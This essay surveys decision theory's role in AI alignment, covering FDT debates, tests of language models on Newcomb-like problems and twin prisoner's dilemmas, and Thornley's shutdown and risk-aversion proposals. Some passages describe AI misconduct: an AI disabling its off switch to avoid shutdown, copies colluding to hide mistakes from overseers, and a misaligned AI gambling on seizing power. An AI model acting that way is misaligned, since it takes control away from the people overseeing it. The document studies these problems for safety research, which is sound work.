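In *Comment on decision theory*, MIRI's Rob Bensinger says that MIRI worked on counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination because they are gaps in our understanding of how high-quality reasoning works. He denies that the aim was to build AIs that follow FDT. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can reason well about almost anything, would have to consider what would happen if it acted in different ways, so its designers should understand that kind of reasoning.

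Bensinger compares this to probability. People who had never heard of probability theory might, with enough trial and error, build a machine that reasons well about uncertain things, much as evolution produced us. But they would not be able to tell in advance which designs were promising or how safe a particular design would be, and they would struggle to trace faults to their causes.

He also quotes a more mathematical version of the argument from Nate Soares. In this version, a function takes an AI's next action and returns a number for how good the universe will be if the AI takes it. The whole problem of AI is then to find an input that makes the output large. But one first has to choose the right function, which means deciding what "if the AI takes that action" means, and EDT, CDT and FDT disagree about that.

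MIRI had earlier made a stronger claim than Bensinger's. Soares and Fallenstein called the study of decision theory necessary for aligning AI systems smarter than humans, and they were looking for an idealized procedure that such systems could approximate. On Bensinger's account, the theory could be useful solely by informing the designers' thinking.

Today's language models don't fit either version easily. Developers train them on huge amounts of text and then reinforce good answers, without writing in a rule for evaluating actions. Bensinger's argument can allow for this, because he grants that trial and error might succeed. But it needs at least one case in which decision theory helps people predict how an AI will behave.

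### Choosing how an AI decides

Wei Dai has argued that mainstream decision theorists mostly ask which theory best fits our intuitions about how humans should choose. For alignment, Dai thinks it is probably more productive to ask what would happen if an AI followed each theory, and which outcome we would prefer.

Philosophers who disagree about which act is rational can often agree about what to build, because a designer chooses an AI's policy before the AI has observed anything. Suppose a designer accepts CDT and expects predictors to study her AI's code before they fill their boxes. She then has a causal reason to build an AI that takes one box, just as she would have a causal reason to commit herself to one-boxing in advance. She would disagree with a follower of FDT only about predictions that someone had already made, for example by studying her before she wrote the code.

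At the end of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill considers which decision procedure to code into an AI. He thinks the best one will be "far messier" than EDT, CDT or FDT, and will depend much more on the AI's world and its computing resources. He imagines having a child in a world where long-dead predictors have filled some boxes. He would hope that she adopts EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in the boxes, but CDT if he knew and she didn't. An AI would also need shortcuts, as people do, because its computing resources are limited.

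This is less of a reply to Dai than it may seem, since both judge a procedure by what happens when an agent runs it. Even an AI that relies on a messy collection of shortcuts has to make some choice when it meets a copy of itself. The theories are still useful for describing that choice and working out its consequences, even if none of them describes how the AI reached it.

Dai doesn't expect people to find the correct decision theory soon. In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, Dai argues that any potentially superintelligent AI must be able to find and fix flaws in its own way of making decisions. Nobody has a formal definition of such a flaw, so researchers could not rule out having missed one, however long they looked. Dai compares the situation to factoring a large number, where looking for a good algorithm is easier than trying to find the factors oneself.

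One commenter asked how we could trust an AI to remove its flaws if we couldn't check whether it had any. Dai guesses that humans may already do philosophy well enough to correct their mistakes by further reflection, although the same isn't true of how they make decisions. An AI that did philosophy as well as we do might then eventually reach the right decision theory. But it could do a lot of damage first, and specifying how to do philosophy well doesn't look easier than specifying a decision theory.

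### Copies and predictors

In one example from the training material in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, an experiment from August 2026, two instances of the same AI model sell the same goods at a one-day fair. Both read the same instructions, and each must either hold its price or slash it. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets nothing. If only one slashes, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

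This is the twin prisoner's dilemma with twins that developers can actually make. The copies have identical weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Models choose their words partly at random, so the copies may still act differently, but they have effectively the same probability *p* of holding. As in the original dilemma, slashing is always better (here by one point), whatever the other vendor does. But anything that changes *p* for one copy changes it for the other, and when both hold with probability *p*, each can expect *p* points on average, so the copies do best if they always hold.

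Exact copies may not meet very often. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that they would need the same underlying model, surrounding software and instructions. Near-copies are much more common, because users tend to choose from the few most capable models and different companies train on overlapping data. In practice, then, a decision theory has to cover how an agent should treat a partner that reasons only somewhat as it does, and this is the least developed part of FDT.

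AI systems can also face Newcomb-like problems with humans. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. The records would probably favour careful driving, since the car has fewer accidents on careful days and loses only a little time. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they are always careful, drivers start cutting in front of them. Journeys then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The manufacturer needed to know what would happen if its cars were known to drive carefully every day, and the experiment only measured the effects of driving carefully on days when other drivers couldn't tell.

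### What a learner learns

Bell and colleagues then proved results about how certain learning programs behave when they face such problems. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. The programs they studied keep a running estimate of the reward each act brings and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how likely the program is to take one box but cannot foresee each individual choice. If that probability is *p*, taking one box earns 10*p* on average and taking two earns 10*p* + 5, so the program's estimates favour two boxes at every value of *p*. As the program takes two boxes more often, *p* and its average reward both fall. It would earn 10 per round if it always took one box, compared with 5 if it always took two.

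The general result uses the philosophical concept of ratifiability. A policy is ratifiable if, given that you follow it, no available act would do better than the ones it selects. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program keeps trying every act and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In this Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. In the Death in Damascus problem, the only one is to choose a city by tossing a fair coin. A common kind of program, which nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate, can't choose between the cities with equal probability, so it never settles on a policy in that problem.

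The result depends on how the predictor works. If she foresaw each actual choice with a fixed accuracy, taking one box would earn the program more, and it would learn to do so. Still, the result is an example of the foresight Bensinger wanted, because people used a concept from decision theory to work out where a learning program could end up before anyone ran it. It only partly supports him, since the concept was not MIRI's and the proof does not require FDT or UDT.

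### What models answer

Researchers can also ask language models directly. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some of the questions have a right answer, such as what EDT recommends in a given case, while others ask for the model's own attitude. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, their main finding was that models that did better on the questions with right answers were more likely to favour taking one box, as were models that did better on general tests of ability.

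The dataset, now known as DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, of which 407 test capability and 130 test attitudes. The research group Epoch AI notes that random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right, and that the best possible score should be at or close to 100%. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. The capability questions can therefore measure little further improvement in the strongest models.

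The link between ability and attitude has persisted. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. The models may have picked up this attitude from their training text, so the finding is not necessarily evidence against CDT. LessWrong's users have written a great deal in favour of taking one box in Newcomb's problem, while most decision theorists would take both. According to surveys collected in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a post from June 2025, 73% of decision theorists prefer two boxes and 20% prefer one, whereas on LessWrong 7% prefer two and 63% prefer one.

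DTBench also can't show whether a model prefers FDT to EDT, because its attitude scores only record whether an answer agrees with EDT, CDT, both or neither. The Kimi experiment's designers asked some models directly which theory is correct. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in 100 of 100 answers, though Fable often added that it preferred theories of this general kind.

Smaller tests compare a model's choices with what each decision theory recommends. The June 2025 post asked nine models about Newcomb's problem, and all nine chose one box, one of them only after the tester insisted on an answer. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* repeated the question in early 2026 with seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all of them again took one box. The six that also answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke. FDT recommends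 taking one box and smoking, but a follower of EDT who accepts the tickle defence would make the same choices, so these two problems don't distinguish the two theories.

The same test then reduced the million dollars to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, which the post takes as a sign that they had never favoured one box on principle. But EDT and FDT also recommend switching unless the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one box is worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99, and two boxes are worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01. Grok calculated roughly the same values and still chose one box, so its answer followed neither theory. These results come from single conversations, and the post warns that the wording may have affected them.

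### Training a model towards CDT

The Kimi experiment tested whether training a model on its choices could change the views it states. Its designers gave Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma, including the one with the two vendors. At each training step, Kimi made 16 attempts at each version. Each attempt's score was the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15. Training then reinforced attempts that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it.

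Suppose eight attempts cooperate and eight defect. A cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, so it averages (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07 points. A defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, so it averages 16/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore makes defection more likely, and the same happens with any other mixture. Yet each attempt would earn 1 point if all cooperated and nothing if all defected. As in Bell and colleagues' proofs, the method compares acts while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed, which is how a follower of CDT compares them. If the designers had graded each attempt against an exact duplicate of itself, cooperators would have earned 1 point and defectors 0, and training would have reinforced cooperation.

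The training changed Kimi's views on abstract questions that it had not practised. In a test with 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory after 70 steps as it was before training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. In one of those questions, the model is told that LessWrong's users strongly preferred one box in a survey, and must say whether, given this, it agrees more with EDT or with CDT. Kimi chose CDT 11.8% of the time before training and 25.4% afterwards, so it still usually rejected CDT on this question.

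The experiment's designers say they chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies train their products on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. In ordinary training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker, and other training might easily override it. Even so, the experiment makes Dai's question about design a practical one, because a developer who never thinks about decision theory may still move a model towards one of the theories by how she grades its attempts.

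### Do stated views predict conduct?

In this experiment, Kimi's behaviour and stated views changed in the same direction, but its views depended on how the question was worded. After training, Kimi answered in 18 of 20 samples that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, up from none before. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that problem, it answered no in all 20 samples, both before and after training. In these answers, it usually reasoned its way to LessWrong's view that cooperation is rational. In one transcript from the start of training, Kimi chose to cooperate partly on the grounds that puzzles like this are usually designed to elicit cooperation.

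Kundu and colleagues tested models' choices instead of their opinions. They had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, with ten samples at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

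Kundu and colleagues propose a simple calculation to compare with this. Suppose that both players are set to defect, and one considers cooperating. She treats the similarity score *b* as the probability that the other player would switch with her. With the vendors' payoffs, cooperating is then worth *b* − (1 − *b*) = 2*b* − 1 points and defecting is worth 0, so she should switch if *b* is above 50%. A follower of CDT would regard the score as a mere correlation and defect whatever the score. The written reasoning of most of the models fits the calculation fairly well. It nearly always took the model's own payoff as the goal and seldom mentioned the total for both players, and as the score rose it relied more on the idea that similar reasoners will choose alike.

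Of the other two models, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, even against a player that was supposedly 100% similar, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. Both come from the companies whose larger models named FDT in every answer. The views of a company's best model are therefore a poor guide to how its smaller models will act, though these results don't show any single model contradicting itself.

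Cooperation between copies can help the people who oversee them, for instance when the copies share a task, or harm them, for instance when they cover up each other's mistakes. In either case, it matters what the cooperation depends on. Kundu and colleagues told some models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are no evidence of how another player will choose. Under both FDT and EDT, an agent should ignore such a score. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to it much as they did to a meaningful score, so someone could manipulate agents like these by showing them a made-up number.

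## Whether decision theory has brought philosophers into alignment

In August 2019, MacAskill took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Wei Dai asked him why so few people with a background in philosophy were working on alignment, and suggested that they might not know how many of its problems were philosophical. Dai then posted a list, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, with decision theory at the top. The decision theory section covered the standard disputes, the counterpossibles that FDT relies on, and games between programs that can read each other's code. The list also included infinite ethics, the fair distribution of AI's benefits, and the nature of philosophy.

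Dai also asked philosophers to tell alignment researchers about relevant results from mainstream philosophy. MacAskill agreed there was plenty to do, and at Dai's request he emailed a career guide's author suggesting that it mention alignment to philosophers. But he pointed out that there aren't many philosophers and that most of them already have research projects. Those involved in effective altruism probably thought their skills better suited to global priorities research, which asks how to do the most good with limited resources. He also guessed, from one or two brief impressions, that philosophers doubted the value of "agent foundations", the kind of theoretical work MIRI did, and thought they would need a year of machine learning before they could contribute to anything more technical. If he was right, MIRI's decision theory may have put some philosophers off.

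Readers of the list disagreed about where philosophers would be most useful. One wanted them to work out what it means to treat a system as an agent with goals, and to give the most rigorous arguments they could that AI is dangerous. Dai replied that defining a rational agent by its utility function already worked quite well.

The debate over FDT started a month later, after the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that MacAskill try to find a quick way to get to the bottom of the disagreement. MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in response.

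### Two papers and the journals

One academic, Schwarz, had already studied FDT closely because a philosophy journal had asked him to referee Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he explains that he recommended letting them resubmit it after major revisions, but the editors rejected it because it had already been revised once. Schwarz thinks a publishable paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, be correctly placed in the existing literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. He says this one met only the first standard. He also thinks the theory is wrong, but says this was no reason to reject the paper, since published papers rarely convince him.

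Schwarz found the theory's central idea unclear. In some places Yudkowsky and Soares ask what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. In others they seem to treat this as the same question as what would happen if the agent took one box, and answer that she would get a million dollars. Schwarz objected that if she can see that the box is empty, the natural answer in ordinary English is that she would get an empty box. He also thought the paper should have mentioned David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", which both start from cases like blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma, and that it ignored nearly all of philosophers' detailed versions of CDT.

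Schwarz denies that the editors rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders. He thinks a few more rounds of revision could have made it publishable, and notes that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than one paper in twenty. He is defending his own verdict, but his complaints are specific enough for readers to check.

*The Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus* in May 2020, about three years after MIRI announced it. Soares wrote it with Levinstein, who had a doctorate in philosophy and taught at the University of Illinois. Its main new argument against causal decision theory is a case called Death on Olympus, which adds a third option to the Death in Damascus problem. Escaping Death is now worth $1,000 to the agent and going to Aleppo is free, but she can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to talk to the gods, which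 is worth $1,501 to her.

| The agent goes to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, the agent would do better in either city than on Olympus. A follower of CDT therefore goes to one of the cities, dies there and gets nothing. A follower of FDT expects Death to have foreseen her choice, so she compares $0 in either city with $500 on Olympus and climbs Olympus. A follower of EDT would climb it too.

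Death on Olympus is meant to rule out a reply that causal decision theorists had made about the original Death in Damascus problem. Joyce and Frank Arntzenius have the agent revise her expectations as she deliberates. If fleeing looks better, she becomes more confident that she will flee, which makes staying look better, and so on until she has no preference between the cities. If her life is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1, she reaches that point when she is 50.05% sure that she will stay. Joyce then permits either choice. Revising her expectations can't help in Death on Olympus, because climbing looks worse than going to either city whatever she expects. Still, anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has already accepted this kind of reasoning and could accept it here.

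Levinstein's knowledge of the academic literature probably helped. *Cheating Death in Damascus* answers specific causal decision theorists, credits Gauthier and other forerunners, and avoids the ambiguity that bothered Schwarz with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." Levinstein's academic standing may have mattered less, since a draft has "citations redacted" where it refers to the theory's origins, as is usual when referees aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper. Like the rejected paper, the published one had no general account of counterpossibles, so that gap was not enough to keep FDT out of a leading journal. But the two papers differ in too many ways to tell how much Levinstein contributed to the different outcome.

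Levinstein helped bring MIRI's ideas into philosophy, whereas Dai had hoped that philosophers would bring their results to alignment.

### Conferences

MIRI had been trying to interest academics for years. In May 2015 it helped pay for a workshop in Cambridge about agents who predict their own decisions while making them. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists the philosopher Alan Hájek, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Joyce among the speakers.

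In 2017, Cambridge and LMU Munich started a conference series called "Decision Theory and the Future of AI". It met in Cambridge that year, Munich in 2018 and Canberra in 2019, but the pandemic prevented a fourth meeting in Beijing (Liu, Hartmann and Price, *Decision Theory and the Future of AI*, 2021). The organisers wanted to build an interdisciplinary research community and thought decision theory was a good place to start because philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists already worked on it.

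Functional decision theory (FDT) had a small part in bringing philosophers into alignment. None of the ten talks in the programme of DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) has it in the title, though some addressed related questions. R.A. Briggs argued that cases in which decision theories disagree are rare in real life, and that one can often deal with them by changing other parts of the problem's description. Ramana Kumar presented work with Daniel Kokotajlo that distinguished the search for norms of rational choice from the question of which decision procedures to install in AIs, institutions and, if possible, ourselves. They thought neither causal decision theory (CDT) nor evidential decision theory (EDT) was a good answer to the second question. Ulrike Hahn's talk examined reasons to think decision theory has little relevance to the future of AI.

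The other talks in Cambridge were mostly about causation or agents with limited computing power. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (2018), Johannes Treutlein spoke in Munich about how the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems differs between humans and machines, while other speakers there discussed social networks, physics and moral judgment.

In 2021 the journal *Synthese* published a special issue that grew out of the series. Two of its seven papers are about Newcomb-like problems. Kenny Easwaran classifies decision theories by where in the world they place a hypothetical intervention, and FDT has an obvious place in this scheme. Caspar Oesterheld considers an AI that tries to get the highest score from an overseer. The AI uses a decision theory to choose its acts and the overseer uses one to score them, and Oesterheld works out when each theory describes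 the AI's behaviour. For example, if the overseer follows EDT and gives one-boxing a higher score, an AI that follows CDT will take one box, because doing so causes it to get the higher score.

Another paper in the issue, by Kumar and three other AI researchers, is about stopping AI systems from tampering with the process that rewards them. It is alignment research and has little to do with Newcomb's problem. Cambridge and Munich continued working together until 2024 in a project with the same name. LMU Munich's *Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists questions including how to train machines to make rational decisions and how to make those decisions understandable to people, but it doesn't mention FDT.

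### Where people went

Levinstein is the clearest example of a philosopher who worked on FDT and then moved to an AI company. An old University of Illinois profile describes him as a proponent of the theory "on some days". By 2022 he had a Mellon Foundation grant to study how AI makes decisions (Winans, *Studying the decisions of artificial intelligence*, 2022). He later co-wrote a paper arguing that researchers still had no working lie detector for language models. According to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026), he had been on leave at Anthropic and would give up his tenured post that autumn to stay there. In response to the blog's question about whether any tenured philosopher had done this before, a reader mentioned Lisa Miracchi Titus, who had left the University of Denver for Meta.

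But Levinstein was interested in AI risk before he wrote about FDT. A biography from soon after he left Bristol in 2015, on the website of the Brazilian research institute IEA-USP, lists existential risk from AI among his interests. His *Curriculum Vitæ* shows that he spent the next year at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, a centre for research on such risks. His interest in AI may have led him to MIRI's decision theory, rather than the other way round.

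Oesterheld, who wrote one of the *Synthese* papers and helped create DTBench, has a doctorate in computer science. According to MATS's page on him, he now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. There he tries to improve how models reason about questions where people have to rely on argument because nobody can verify the answers, and he has done much of this work with Anthropic. Decision theory is full of such questions, so his earlier research led naturally to this job. But he had decided to work on AI by early 2010, when MIRI was only starting to develop its theories.

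The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay "Can you control the past?" rejects causal decision theory. It argues that if you had an exact copy far away, you would in a sense control what the copy does, although you couldn't affect it causally. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic on the character of its model Claude and on the "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave. He has said he took the job partly to help with such documents, which he considers an unprecedented technical and philosophical challenge. Someone with no view about Newcomb's problem could agree with him. His colleague Amanda Askell, who works on alignment, lists decision theory among her fields but wrote her doctoral thesis on infinite ethics.

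Kokotajlo is a marginal case. He trained in philosophy and in 2017 worked on the question Dai cared about, but he is now best known for forecasting how AI will develop.

### Decision theory without Newcomb's problem

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, uses decision theory in alignment more directly than any of these people, and takes hardly anything from the debate about FDT. In the Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley*, he calls his project "constructive decision theory", which means using ideas from decision theory to design and train AI systems.

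Thornley has mainly worked on the shutdown problem, the problem of ensuring that a powerful AI never resists being switched off. Making the AI indifferent between being shut down early and running for longer isn't enough if it has ordinary preferences, because the indifference disappears as soon as either prospect improves slightly. The AI then has a reason to prevent shutdown or to cause it. Thornley therefore proposes giving the AI preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. It would then have no preference between futures of different lengths, even if one of them became slightly better.

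Thornley has proved that this condition, along with some other plausible ones, leads to a rule he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent maximizes expected utility but ignores the probability of each length. Suppose an AI's goal is to make as many machine parts as possible. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will shut it down after 10 parts, and otherwise it will make 100. Disabling the switch takes as long as making one part and cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 1%. The expected output is 55 parts if it leaves the switch alone (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100) and 98.1 if it disables the switch (0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 99), so an ordinary maximizer disables it. Under Neutrality+, the AI compares 10 parts with 9 if it is shut down early, and 100 with 99 if it is not, so it leaves the switch alone.

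This is irrational by the standards of CDT, because the AI ignores an important effect of its own act. That doesn't count against the proposal, since Thornley is looking for a rule that would make an AI safe and useful, which is the second of Kumar and Kokotajlo's projects. He and his co-authors have trained simple learning programs to follow the condition and are now trying it on larger ones.

Another of his proposals uses the economic theory of risk. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill argue for training AIs to prefer, for example, a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. If such an AI turned out to have bad goals, it might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of taking a small chance of seizing power. Thornley draws on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which implies that slight caution about small bets goes with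 extreme caution about large ones. Someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she was, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. A slightly risk-averse AI might therefore still take enough risks to be useful, but be unwilling to gamble on rebellion if its goals were bad.

The theorem is about agents who consistently maximize expected utility, and a trained model may not do that. In reply to readers, Thornley said he was unsure whether training could make a superintelligent AI reliably risk-averse in situations unlike those in its training. He thinks the chances are good enough to justify trying.

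Neither philosopher came to this work through FDT. Thornley had mostly written about the moral importance of future generations before he turned to AI, and had a fellowship for philosophers at the Center for AI Safety. MacAskill had rejected FDT years earlier. Their joint proposal relies on expected utility, which MacAskill and MIRI had never disagreed about.

### Why philosophers passed the questions over

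In October 2025 Dai raised the matter again in comments on an essay about AI progress by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. A few philosophers had said the 2019 list was helpful, but Dai knew of nobody who had followed it up with work of their own. Askell was the only professional philosopher Dai could name who worked directly on alignment. Dai found this alarming and compared AI companies to a team building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists.

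Ord replied that nearly all academic philosophers had never heard of these problems and probably wouldn't change fields if they had. He estimated that about 50 philosophers were involved in effective altruism or AI safety. Some of them hadn't seen the list, and others weren't convinced that its problems were the best use of their time. He also saw little sign that people developing AI wanted such work or would use it.

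Thornley said he had moved to AI safety full-time and knew of at least a few philosophers working on alignment at Anthropic. He had seriously considered the questions on Dai's list, including the standard debates in decision theory, but had decided they were too hard to settle. He said that for each one he would have to read at least ten papers and probably write a book, and would then fail to convince philosophers with different basic intuitions. Derek Parfit spent decades on his book *On What Matters*, and very few philosophers accept its conclusions. Thornley added that proofs in decision theory show that every possible answer has some unwelcome implication.

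Dai thought that if the problems were so hard, people should slow down AI development. Thornley was more hopeful that obedient AI assistants could help by mapping out every view, with the objections to it and the replies. Dai doubted that this would be enough, because the number of arguments grows exponentially and philosophers who have read the same ones still disagree. By then Dai was asking less of philosophers than in 2019, suggesting that they could start by explaining the problems clearly to AI researchers and the public, without trying to solve them.

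Thornley's explanation suggests why training in decision theory has been more useful in alignment than the field's best-known dispute. A decision theorist can turn a vague wish, such as that an AI shouldn't mind being switched off, into a precise condition on preferences and prove what follows from it. She is also used to judging arguments when there is no agreed answer to check them against, which is the skill Oesterheld wants models to have. But she needs experiments to find out whether a neural network will acquire the preferences that a proof assumes, so MacAskill was probably right that many philosophers would have to learn some machine learning first.

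It is much harder to tell whether decision theory drew anyone into the field. Levinstein and Oesterheld were both interested in AI before they published on these problems, and Thornley came from ethics. Most of these people also had ties to effective altruism, which encourages its members to work on AI risk whatever they studied. One can't separate these influences by looking only at people who made the move. One would have to know whether decision theorists go into alignment more often than other philosophers who are equally worried about AI, and there are too few cases to tell.
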